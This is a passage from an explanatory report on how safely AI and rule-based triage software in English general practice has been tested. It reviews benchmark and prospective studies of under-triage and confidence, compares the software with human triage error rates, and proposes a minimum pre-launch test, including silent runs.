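| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12, depending on the judge | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12, depending on the judge | 0 of 12 |
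| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored as C (24 to 48 hours). When Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the answers to the two symptoms-only vignettes, they found that the models had advised same-day care. For suspected ketoacidosis, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The judges scored this advice as C because the scale has no level between "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". The missing same-day level would be a serious flaw in a test for English general practice, where "GP today" is one of the main dispositions.

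Free text did not always make the models look worse. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Because free text can raise or lower a score, a buyer can't adjust a published score for its format by a fixed amount.

The two teams also disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The doctor who audited answers for the Macquarie team did not accept that the asthma cases needed the emergency department, and judged a sampled "be seen today" answer to the symptoms-only version appropriate and safe. Part of the 52% is therefore a dispute about asthma care, although this was one doctor's opinion against that of three.

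Neither study establishes how safe ChatGPT Health is. The first tested the product, but only on two difficult emergencies and four easy ones, with one style of prompt, over three days in January. The second tested only other models, as ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. The 52% and 17% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first includes all 16 variations. On the four unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health made one error. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Pulse, objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and said the company continually updates it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the original study, acknowledges that performance may change and says the team will test later versions.

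The original study is still useful to someone deciding whether to let software act alone, because it found that this product sometimes told people with either of two life-threatening conditions to wait a day or more. A few cases are enough to show that such a fault exists, but showing that it is rare takes far more.

### When information arrives a little at a time

Both studies gave the software the whole case at once, but patients tend to reveal details gradually. The breathless woman described earlier would mention her flight and sore calf only if prompted.

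In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six language models judge urgency as a conversation between a triage nurse and a patient unfolds. They measured agreement with the correct urgency on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and larger errors lower the score more. Given the complete hospital record, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.70. All six models scored lower when they saw conversations based on the same records, and most improved little, if at all, after the first four lines, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference to their scores.

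In another experiment, the models and three expert clinicians worked through 50 of these conversations and chose when to commit to a decision. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.887 and 0.943 (the paper's abstract gives the top score as 0.929). The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. The conversations evidently contained the necessary information, since the clinicians used it. The models could also identify red flags in the later lines when asked, so they seem to have trouble changing their decision once the red flags appear.

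These results come from hospital triage and use conversations written by an LLM. The models had extended reasoning turned off, but turning it on did not help the larger ones. A better-designed commercial product might do much better, but its supplier would need to show this by testing it on conversations, because a high score on complete records doesn't predict good performance in conversation.

Software also has to detect when it has too little information. A patient who writes only "I feel dizzy" could be having a stroke or have missed a meal. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built 500 cases from real and simulated consultations and patient messages, and split many of them into stages. At each stage, the correct response is to ask for more information, advise self-care, or recommend either a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. They scored 11 models on 269 stages reserved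 for testing.

When the right action was to ask a question, the models asked one only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. A gatekeeper that did this might book the dizzy patient an appointment for next Tuesday before anyone had asked about weakness on one side of the body.

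The instruction did not tell the models to ask questions first, as a triage product's instructions presumably would, so the 33.5% reflects their default behaviour more than what they are capable of. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified each answer by the action it amounted to. One of two human reviewers agreed with only 85% of its classifications in a sample, often disagreeing because an answer mixed questions with advice. Such answers may also leave patients unsure which part to act on.

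The models failed in different ways, which a single score would have hidden. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the cases that needed urgent care, but it recommended professional care in 57% of cases that didn't need it or weren't yet clear. Gemini Pro did so in only 15% of those cases, but it failed to recommend professional care in 64% of the cases that needed it. A surgery using GPT-5.5 would have many unnecessary appointments, while one using Gemini Pro would have fewer but leave some very ill patients at home.

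### Whether the software knows when it is wrong

Suppliers often propose that software should handle the cases where its confidence score is high and pass the rest to a person. This is safe only if the score is low in the cases the software gets dangerously wrong.

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) compared how confident models were in their correct answers and in their severe under-triage errors, using a benchmark of 4,041 simulated triage conversations based on emergency department records. An error counted as severe when a model put a patient from the two most urgent of five levels into one of the two least urgent. Most of the models that made enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident in their severe errors.

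That is encouraging for newer systems, but a lower average doesn't by itself make a handover rule safe. A buyer needs to know what proportion of severe errors fall below the confidence level at which the software would hand the case to a person. If the rule catches seven in ten severe errors, the other three still go through unsupervised.

GPT-5.6 also rated the patient as less urgent than the hospital had in 37% of conversations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 41%. Many of these ratings differed from the hospital's by only one level, and some of the hospital's ratings may have been wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite research on more than five million emergency visits, about a third of which met the researchers' definition of mistriage, though only 3.3% of all visits were under-triaged.

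Asking good questions proved to be a separate skill from using the answers. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, drew out 68% of what the simulated patients could have told it, more than any other model, but it had the highest under-triage rate, at 62%, when all the models judged the same finished conversations. A test that measures only how thoroughly software questions patients could therefore lead buyers to choose the wrong product.

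### Testing the patient and the software together

LLMs played the patients in the ELICITED conversations, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, to respond to as if they were at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a site they trusted, often the NHS website.

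Participants chose one of five dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right disposition 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right disposition less than 45% of the time. The control group did about as well on disposition and better on conditions. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

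The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when the model named a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer.

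Software that books the appointment itself would avoid part of this problem, because the patient wouldn't have to interpret the advice. It would still depend on what the patient chose to type. Some participants ignored bad advice, and automatic booking would remove that chance.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57% of the time, more often than the real participants did, and their results in each scenario only weakly predicted how real people did. Simulated patients are useful for finding faults cheaply, but passing a test with them is poor evidence that the software will work with the public.

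The trial took place in the autumn of 2024, so its models are old. The table lists what each of these studies tested.

| Study | Who played the patient | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Srirag and colleagues | Scripts written by LLMs or clinicians | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Gemma 4, two sizes of Qwen 3.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | Staged messages based on consultations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash Lite, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-32B, MedGemma 27B, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
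| Zhu and colleagues | An LLM working from hospital records | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, GLM-4.7-Flash, gpt-oss-20B, Gemma-4-12B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, five Qwen models |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the most recent of these tests, and those models may well do better, including with real users. But Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores on medical benchmarks might not mean better results in practice. The test results are most useful as a list of weaknesses to look for in whichever version a surgery is about to buy.

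### How many emergencies a test needs

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested fairly recent models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. ChatGPT-5.5's rate was therefore 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

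Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. Suppose software misses a proportion *p* of emergencies. The chance that it misses none in a test of *n* separate emergencies is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system misses none of the *n* emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level. This limit is the miss rate at which the system would have a 5% chance of missing none, and the approximation holds when that rate is small. After 50 emergencies without a miss, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 emergencies with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

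The emergencies in a test have to differ from each other. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies covered only four conditions. If it handles a condition the same way every time, the test is closer to four cases than 128. While 128 independent successes would suggest a miss rate below 2.4%, four successes out of four are compatible with failing on about half of all emergency conditions, even if the researchers had picked the four at random.

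Few live requests are emergencies, so a test that uses them has to be large. If 1 request in 100 is an emergency, a test needs about 30,000 requests to include 300 emergencies. At the October 2025 average of roughly 1,400 online submissions per practice per month, one practice would take 21 months to receive that many, while 21 practices would take one month. A two-week pilot at a single surgery can reveal problems with the booking system, but it can't show that the software rarely misses emergencies.

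Missing 1% of emergencies may still be too many. Practices in England received 6.1 million clinical submissions in July 2026. If 1 in 100 was an emergency and software handled every submission, a 1% miss rate would mean about 610 missed emergencies a month. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many emergencies staff miss now, so the test should measure their miss rate too.

### A minimum test before launch

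The following steps would give a buyer reasonable evidence about software that will act unsupervised. A supplier could do most of them once for many surgeries, provided the surgeries use the same version and settings.

1. Write down the version, the settings and the decisions the software will make alone. Set the pass marks before anyone sees a result, including the highest acceptable miss rate for emergencies and the number of extra urgent appointments the surgery could cope with.
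2. Collect at least 300 different emergencies from past requests, in the patients' own words, along with routine requests and some that are too vague to triage. The supplier should not have seen any of them. Hospital records can help to find the emergencies, which avoids searching through 30,000 requests at this stage.
3. Have at least two clinicians grade each request without seeing the software's answer, on a scale that matches the dispositions the surgery actually uses. Keep a record of their disagreements, because software can't be expected to match a standard on which clinicians are split.
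4. Run the complete product, including its fixed rules and booking system, and not just the model inside it. Repeat the cases in different wordings. Add details that shouldn't matter, such as a friend's reassurance or a normal blood test, and check that the disposition stays the same.
5. Watch members of the public use it, including people who struggle with forms or with English. Give them scenarios to act out, and record what they leave out and where they give up. The numbers should be large enough to compare groups of patients.
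6. Run it silently on live requests, as described below.
7. Repeat the relevant steps whenever the supplier changes the model or the surgery changes a threshold.

In a silent run, patients send real requests and the software works out a disposition for each, but neither patients nor staff see it. Staff triage as usual, so the surgery saves no time. If the product asks its own questions, patients should answer them, and staff should triage from the full set of answers. Otherwise the run would test the software on different information from what it would have in normal use.

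A clinician outside the triage team should review the results every day. If the software rates a request as an emergency and staff rate it as routine, the software may be right, so the patient shouldn't have to wait until the study ends to find out.

Emergencies that both the software and the staff missed are harder to find than cases where they disagreed. Suppose they both call 29,000 of 30,000 requests non-urgent, and clinicians re-read 1,000 of these at random without finding an emergency. By the same 3 ÷ *n* rule, up to 0.3% of the 29,000, or 87 patients, could still be emergencies. If about 300 emergencies are expected in total, that is far too many to support a claim that the software misses fewer than 1% of them. The surgery should therefore also check all 30,000 requests against hospital admissions and deaths over the following weeks. This will find a patient whose "constipation"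 ended in an operation for a burst appendix, but not one who was wrongly told to wait and recovered anyway.

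## What happened when systems met real patients

Few researchers have tested triage software on real patients in primary care. For their October 2026 review, Alamoudi and colleagues at the University of Manchester looked for prospective studies, which collect data on patients as they arrive, and excluded vignettes and simulations. They screened 1,428 records and kept four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. No study of machine learning or generative AI qualified, although GP surgeries already use both.

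| Tool and country | Patients | Compared with | Safe | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | 877 | A triage nurse | 97.6% | 17.2% | 29% |
| Prototype symptom checker, Canada | 300 in primary care, 281 in emergency departments | A doctor | 85% in primary care | 2% of all 581 | 27% in emergency departments |
| COVID-19 self-triage tool, United States | 950, in 1,129 sessions | Emergency department visits within 48 hours | Not reported | 2 of the 16 who went | Not reported |
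| "Should I see a doctor?" app, Netherlands | 126 | A telephone nurse | 81% | 11% | 8% |

The figures in each column don't measure the same thing. The Canadian team counted a result as safe only if it matched the doctor's exactly, but counted under-triage only if the missed urgency could have caused harm. Their 2% also includes both primary care patients and people already in an emergency department. The Dutch figures cover only the choice of whether to call a doctor, and come from 126 of 4,456 people who answered the researchers' questions.

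Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got a safe triage rate of 91% (95% confidence interval 32% to 99.5%). They treat the result as exploratory, since the interval is compatible with safe triage for anywhere from about a third of patients to nearly all of them.

Some prospective evidence supports using machine learning to choose which department a patient should visit. *Evolution of the "Internet Plus Health Care" Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* describes a system at Xinhua Hospital in China that chose correctly among 79 outpatient departments for 91.5% of patients. This task is closer to care navigation than to triage, because the system doesn't judge how soon the patient needs to be seen.

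### How Omaolo came to be 97.6% safe

Omaolo is Finland's national online health service, and its symptom checker is a class IIa medical device. Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024), in *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, tested it at 18 health centres between 2018 and 2020. Patients who came in for care answered the software's questions alone, and a nurse then triaged them without knowing the software's answer. Both used a scale from immediate treatment, through treatment within 2, 10, 24 or 72 hours, to self-care.

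The published figures give this breakdown of the 877 patients.

| Omaolo's answer compared with the nurse's | Patients | How the study classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more levels too urgent | 142 | Safe |
| One level too urgent | 113 | Safe |
| The same | 471 | Safe |
| One level not urgent enough | 130 | Safe |
| Non-urgent or self-care, when the nurse said urgent | 21 | Potentially unsafe |

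The middle row gives the 53.7% exact-match rate. The last two rows add up to the 17.2% under-triage rate, and the first four add up to the 97.6% safety rate. Under this definition of safety, a patient whom the nurse wanted treated within two hours could be told to come within ten and still count as safe, and a program that sent every patient straight to hospital would score 100%.

Liu and colleagues took the one-level allowance and their 97% target from an earlier study in which GPs gave safe advice on 97% of written cases. Their headline result therefore compares Omaolo's score on real patients, few of them seriously ill, with doctors' scores on written cases. On a stricter measure of agreement with the nurse, they found that Omaolo did only slightly better than random guessing for most symptoms.

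Nine of the 21 potentially unsafe answers went to patients with tooth or mouth problems, 15% of all the dental patients, and six went to patients with respiratory infections. A group of nine reviewed the 21 cases and found no sign that any patient had been in danger. The paper calls the group external, but five of its members worked on Omaolo. The reviewers also could not check what had happened to the patients, because the researchers collected no medical records.

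After seeing the software's answers, the nurses changed 19 of their own assessments, each time moving closer to the software's. They often explained that the patient had told the software something different. Some of the apparent errors in the table may therefore be the nurses' rather than the software's.

In this study, Omaolo covered 15 complaints, including cough, heartburn and back pain, but not abdominal pain or chest pain. The study's protocol, *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, used vignettes for rare and acute cases because the researchers couldn't test them extensively in real life. The results are therefore weakest for these cases, which an unsupervised gatekeeper most needs to recognise.

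### Why the four studies did not measure harm

In the Omaolo study, a nurse saw every patient whatever the software advised. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also meant the researchers could only compare the software's advice with the nurse's assessment, made within minutes of each other. To find harm, they would have had to let the advice take effect, or follow the patients long enough to learn which had been right. Liu and colleagues suggest later researchers could look for return visits and hospital stays within 30 days.

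The American team came closest, by checking who went to an emergency department. They found that 53% of the patients the COVID-19 tool had classed as emergencies did not go within 48 hours. Attendance figures alone can't show whether the software over-triaged these patients or they ignored good advice.

Alamoudi and colleagues write that no study reported a serious adverse event due to the software, but their results table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies. A supplier who quotes the statement should also quote the table. None of the four studies broke down triage accuracy by patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

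### Shorter waits at Groves Medical Centre

Smart Triage acts on patients without a clinician. At Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, south-west London, it questioned patients, set the urgency and offered them slots, allocating 91% of appointments without staff. Suwar, an NHS clinical AI fellow, reports in the slide set *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* that it uses rules each practice can customise and no machine learning. It works more like NHS Pathways than ChatGPT, although its supplier calls it AI.

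The consultancy Unity Insights evaluated the system between October 2023 and February 2024, with funding from one of England's health innovation networks. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports that the wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three. The share of patients booked for the same day fell from 62% to 19%.

If same-day patients waited no time and everyone else waited the average, the mean wait across all patients would have fallen by about 40%, from 0.38 × 11 ≈ 4.2 days to 0.81 × 3 ≈ 2.4 days. That is still a large improvement, but the share of patients who had to wait for another day more than doubled, from 38% to 81%.

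The patients who matter most for safety are the 43 in every 100 who would previously have had a same-day appointment and now waited. If the software was right, most of them never needed one, and the surgery had been filling its urgent slots with people who phoned early. Anyone with early appendicitis whom the software wrongly told to wait would also be in this group. The obvious check would have been to look at the group's later hospital admissions.

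Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) says the study's evaluators assessed acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and effects on health inequalities. Its list of key findings has no under-triage rate and no count of missed emergencies or admissions. Yet the article claims that the study proved an autonomous clinical system "safe and effective". The finding closest to a safety measure is that 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment. But a patient whom the software had wrongly told to wait might go to an emergency department instead of returning to the surgery, and would not be included in a count of repeat appointments.

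The practice also lengthened GP appointments from 10 to 15 minutes, and 85% of appointments booked through the system were face to face. Either change could reduce repeat visits even if triage had not improved. The practice delivered 8% more appointments per working day with no extra staff. If every appointment had grown by half, that would have taken 62% more clinical time (1.08 × 1.5 = 1.62). Some of the time presumably came from clinicians who no longer sorted requests, and some appointments were probably with staff whose slots stayed the same length. The published accounts don't show how much each contributed.

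Patients broadly liked the system. In Suwar's slides, 73% found it easier to use than the old route, although overall satisfaction fell from 93% to 89%. Access also improved at a second Smart Triage practice, in Sutton Coldfield. Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health* reports that calls by 8am on Mondays fell from over 200 to an average of 80. Like the results of the Sussex pilot of the NHS App tool, these figures show how easily patients got through but give little evidence of whether the software sorted them correctly.

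### What 1.55 million Australian encounters measured

The largest evaluation comes from Australia, where nurses on the Healthdirect helpline use Infermedica's probabilistic software. The evaluation covers 1,552,592 encounters from April 2023 to March 2025, in every state and territory except Queensland, according to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*. Callers said where they intended to go before and after triage.

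Healthdirect and Infermedica carried out the evaluation themselves, and Healthdirect Australia's *Research publications* lists the service's chief executive, Bettina McMahon, as first author. McMahon told social media followers that the intention to go to an emergency department had fallen by 33%, but the counts show a much smaller change.

| Callers who intended to | Before triage | After triage |
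|---|---|---|
| Do something, but were unsure what | 670,502 | 2,557 |
| Use non-urgent care | 330,279 | 820,800 |
| Go to an emergency department in person | 119,414 | 105,349 |

The number of callers heading for an emergency department fell by 12%, from 119,414 to 105,349. The 33% fall is the relative change between the evaluation's percentages, 36.7% before and 24.6% after, which don't use all encounters as their base. The counts imply bases of about 325,000 before and 428,000 after. As a share of all 1.55 million encounters, the figure fell from 7.7% to 6.8%. The rise in non-urgent care, from 21% to 53%, does use all encounters, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

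A net figure also doesn't show how many callers moved in each direction. Some of the 670,502 callers who had been unsure will have learned that they needed the emergency department, which is a success for triage even though it adds to the count. The clearest result is that almost everyone ended the call with a plan.

It is unknown whether callers followed the advice. According to the evaluation itself, people may not do what they say they will, and nobody has yet shown better health or lower costs as a result. Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* (2026) goes further and says that the helpline redirects 62% of consumers "safely" away from emergency departments. But callers' intentions, recorded at the end of a phone call, can't show that the redirection was safe.

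In *Outcomes of a state-wide virtual emergency department in Victoria, Australia*, Sher, Jessup and colleagues (2026) used linked data to study how the service's patients used emergency departments and hospitals. The same method could show where Healthdirect's callers went.

Nurses agreed with 83.3% of the software's recommendations, which is a more useful number for judging unsupervised triage. When they disagreed, they generally chose a more urgent level. If "generally" means more than half the time, the nurses raised the urgency in at least 8% of encounters, even though Healthdirect had set the software to over-triage. The Medical Republic quotes two explanations from the evaluation: nurses could pick up things the software couldn't, such as distress in the caller's voice, or the software was wrong. Both are reasons to be careful about removing the nurse. The 83.3% may also overstate how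 often the two would agree independently, because the nurses were using the software when they decided.

The agreement figure doesn't cover Healthdirect's online symptom checker, which works without a nurse. Healthdirect Australia has commissioned Macquarie University's Australian Institute of Health Innovation to independently review the accuracy and safety of its AI-powered triage services.

### Two English tools, one set of results

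*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, posted by NHS researchers in June 2025, compared Visiba Triage with GPs on 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments in the first half of 2024. The software and the GPs assigned the same urgency level, out of eight, in 83.7% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. Where they differed, the software was more likely to over-triage. GPs reclassified none of its non-urgent cases as emergencies.

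That is a better result than Omaolo's, on a finer scale. But 649 patients are too few to rule out a rare and serious error. Even if the software had rated all of them non-urgent, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would still allow for a missed emergency in about 1 in 216, and it must have rated fewer than that non-urgent. The study also checked the software's ratings only against the GP's opinion. Suwar describes Visiba's logic as rule-based too, so this study doesn't fill the gap that the Manchester reviewers found for machine learning.

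The trial of PATCHS AI Triage, a machine-learning product, is the most likely to fill that gap. Its register entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), describes a plan to randomly assign 20 practices to switch the feature on and 20 to continue without it for a year. The researchers expected at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests. The trial was due to finish in April 2026, and the entry contains no results. An earlier study of the product, *Patient experiences of an online consultation system*, covered patients' experience of using the form.

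Even a good result would not settle the main safety question, which is whether urgent cases go unrecognised. The trial's primary outcome is the proportion of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late, and practice staff define which requests are urgent or emergencies. If the software and the receptionist both mistake early appendicitis for constipation, the request is left out of this measure, however long the patient waits.

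The software can also change what gets counted, because a prediction that staff leave unchanged becomes the practice's decision. If the software flagged many mild requests as urgent and staff dealt with them quickly, the proportion completed late would fall even if no seriously ill patient was helped sooner. The researchers also plan to measure the software's accuracy, and a buyer should wait for that result before relying on the result about delays.

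### A chatbot in a Boston clinic, with a doctor watching

For conversational LLMs, the closest evidence comes from a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that takes a history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred adults used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary in advance.

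Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies and booked the appointments before patients used AMIE, so AMIE did not decide who needed to be seen. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, or whose main language wasn't English. Participants also needed a computer because the chat didn't run on a phone. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

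None of those doctors had to stop a conversation. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as 3% for this carefully chosen group. The doctors did step in three times without stopping the chat, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. A gatekeeper has to get the first two tasks right, and without a supervisor the software would have had to do them.

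Three internists reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. In blind comparisons, other doctors rated AMIE's management plans as about as safe as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective. But the clinicians had been sent AMIE's list before they made their own, so the comparison was not between independent opinions.

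Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected performance to suffer only slightly. The supplier of such a product could make the same kind of switch without telling the surgery that bought it.

The Lancet later published the study. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor had since rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. The researchers conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, likewise said that a study in which a doctor watched every chat can't show how safe the chats would be unsupervised.

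### How accurate people are

Triage software can make mistakes and still improve on current practice, so it matters how often human triagers get it wrong. Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, reviewed the evidence for Ireland's Health Research Board. They screened 10,687 records, kept 14 studies and rated the certainty of every finding as very low. In most of the studies, nurses, doctors or lay call handlers triaged adults by telephone.

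Estimates of under-triage on general triage lines ranged from 1.6% to 13.1%, largely because researchers measured different things. The lowest estimate counted only callers who turned out to need an ambulance when a doctor visited them at home within six hours. In another study, the rate for the same group of callers rose from 8.7% after one day to 10.6% after three and 13.1% after seven. With longer follow-up, researchers find more mistakes, but they also count people who were fine when they phoned and fell ill later. A specialist line for pregnant women had a rate of 16%.

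Results were worse for some emergencies. At a Dutch out-of-hours service, human staff doing telephone triage missed 26.5% of patients who were having a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke), and 21.5% of those with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks.

One study looked at callers aged 30 and over with abdominal pain, like the patient with the online form. Assessors judged that 7.9% of these calls were under-triaged enough to matter clinically. Over-triage was 2.4% in the GP-led service and 9.5% in the nurse-led one. This suggests doctors send fewer people for urgent care unnecessarily, though it comes from a single comparison of two services.

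The NHS 111 figures are the closest available measure of how well lay call handlers perform, although clinicians take over some of the calls. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 4.2% of callers whom 111 had sent somewhere other than an ambulance or emergency department were in hospital within three days. Not all of these were errors, because a GP appointment the next morning may have been the right advice and led to the admission. Of the callers 111 did send to an emergency department, 11.3% were classed as non-urgent when they arrived.

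Only one of the general telephone studies measured triage errors by whether callers died or needed organ support. It followed callers with COVID-19 symptoms and found that triage had identified 74% of those who died or needed organ support within 30 days. After the service added loss of taste and smell to its list of symptoms, the figure rose to 86%. But the share of other callers sent for urgent care unnecessarily also rose, from 38.5% to 48.5%.

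These rates and the 2% to 17% under-triage in the Manchester review measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that software and people perform equally well. Most of the human rates come from what happened to callers afterwards, while the software rates mostly come from a clinician's opinion on the day. The human rates also partly reflect software, since 111 call handlers follow NHS Pathways. People who phone an urgent-care line are also probably sicker on average than those in a Finnish waiting room.

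The more recent *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on vignettes based on real cases that had been reported to regulators because someone triaged them wrongly. The symptom checker got 91% of them right and gave safe advice in 94%. This is a good way to find out whether software repeats known errors, but it can't show that software is better than staff, because the researchers chose only cases that staff had got wrong. A fair test would also include an equal number of cases that staff got right and the software might get wrong.

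The same paper cites a review in which members of the public chose the right level of care between 47% and 62% of the time. This comparison is relevant at night, when the alternative to the software may be the patient's own guess.

### Software and staff on the same patients

In a fair comparison, software and staff would triage the same patients without seeing each other's answers, and researchers would then follow those patients to find out which decisions were right. None of these studies does all of this for decisions about urgency.

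Omaolo has the best comparison between software and clinicians, since the nurse judged each patient before seeing the software's result, but nobody followed the patients up. In the Boston study, the researchers followed patients for eight weeks and compared software with clinicians. However, they compared diagnoses and plans, not decisions about how soon to see someone, and the clinicians had AMIE's transcript. The outcomes are most convincing for the COVID-19 callers, but there was no separate software decision to compare with the triage they received.

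When a study uses staff decisions as the reference standard, software can at best match them. If a nurse and a program disagree about a patient with abdominal pain, the study counts the program as wrong, even if the patient needs an operation the next day and the program was right. The present evidence therefore can't establish whether software is safer or more dangerous than the staff it would replace. A silent run at several GP surgeries, in which the software's decisions are recorded but not acted on, could settle the question for a particular product if hospital records were checked for every patient. The 111 research in Yorkshire shows that English researchers can already trace what happens to patients after triage.

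## Deciding which decisions may run without a human check

Surgeries already have to decide which of the software's triage decisions a clinician should read before they take effect, although no study has yet established whether software triages more safely than the staff it would replace. Reading them takes time that clinicians could spend with patients, so it is worthwhile only if it catches enough mistakes.

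### The case for removing the reviewer

NHS England's main argument is about money. In March 2026 its digital products director, Liz Clow, defended a planned NHS App function that would give patients instant advice. She said the NHS can't keep meeting demand in the same ways because "the money isn't there", according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Reading forms is part of that cost. Practices received 6.1 million clinical requests online in July 2026. At two minutes each, reading them would take clinicians about 203,000 hours, a month's work for nearly 1,300 full-time staff.

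This is a good argument for automating some of the work, but not necessarily the human check. HTN reported that a clinician in the Sussex pilot reviewed each summary before the patient heard anything, and NHS England still credits the tool with shorter phone queues. Surgeries already spend much of the time this reading takes, although some of it is receptionists' time.

Phone queues also ration care, because people who can't keep waiting drop out. Callers abandon more than 200,000 NHS 111 calls a month after waiting over 30 seconds, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The institute is a think tank that wants the government to give every citizen an AI "navigation assistant". Nobody triages a caller who gives up, so requiring a human check may protect the patients who get through but disadvantage those who don't. The health secretary, James Murray, told LBC that patients who choose the app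 free up staff for people who would rather phone.

An online form can shorten the phone queue even if a clinician reads every request, and this works well during the day. At three in the morning, a form that needs a clinician's review still leaves the patient waiting, so removing the check would make the most difference then.

Software is also more consistent than receptionists. The Tony Blair Institute notes that it never gets tired, while annual turnover among emergency call takers and 111 advisors can reach 80%. A fixed question tree gives the same result at 8am and 6pm, and once a clinician corrects a fault, every later patient benefits. Until then, the fault affects everyone who gives the same answers, whereas a tired receptionist's mistake affects one patient. LLMs are less consistent than fixed question trees. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran an LLM repeatedly, its output changed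 in a fifth of cases.

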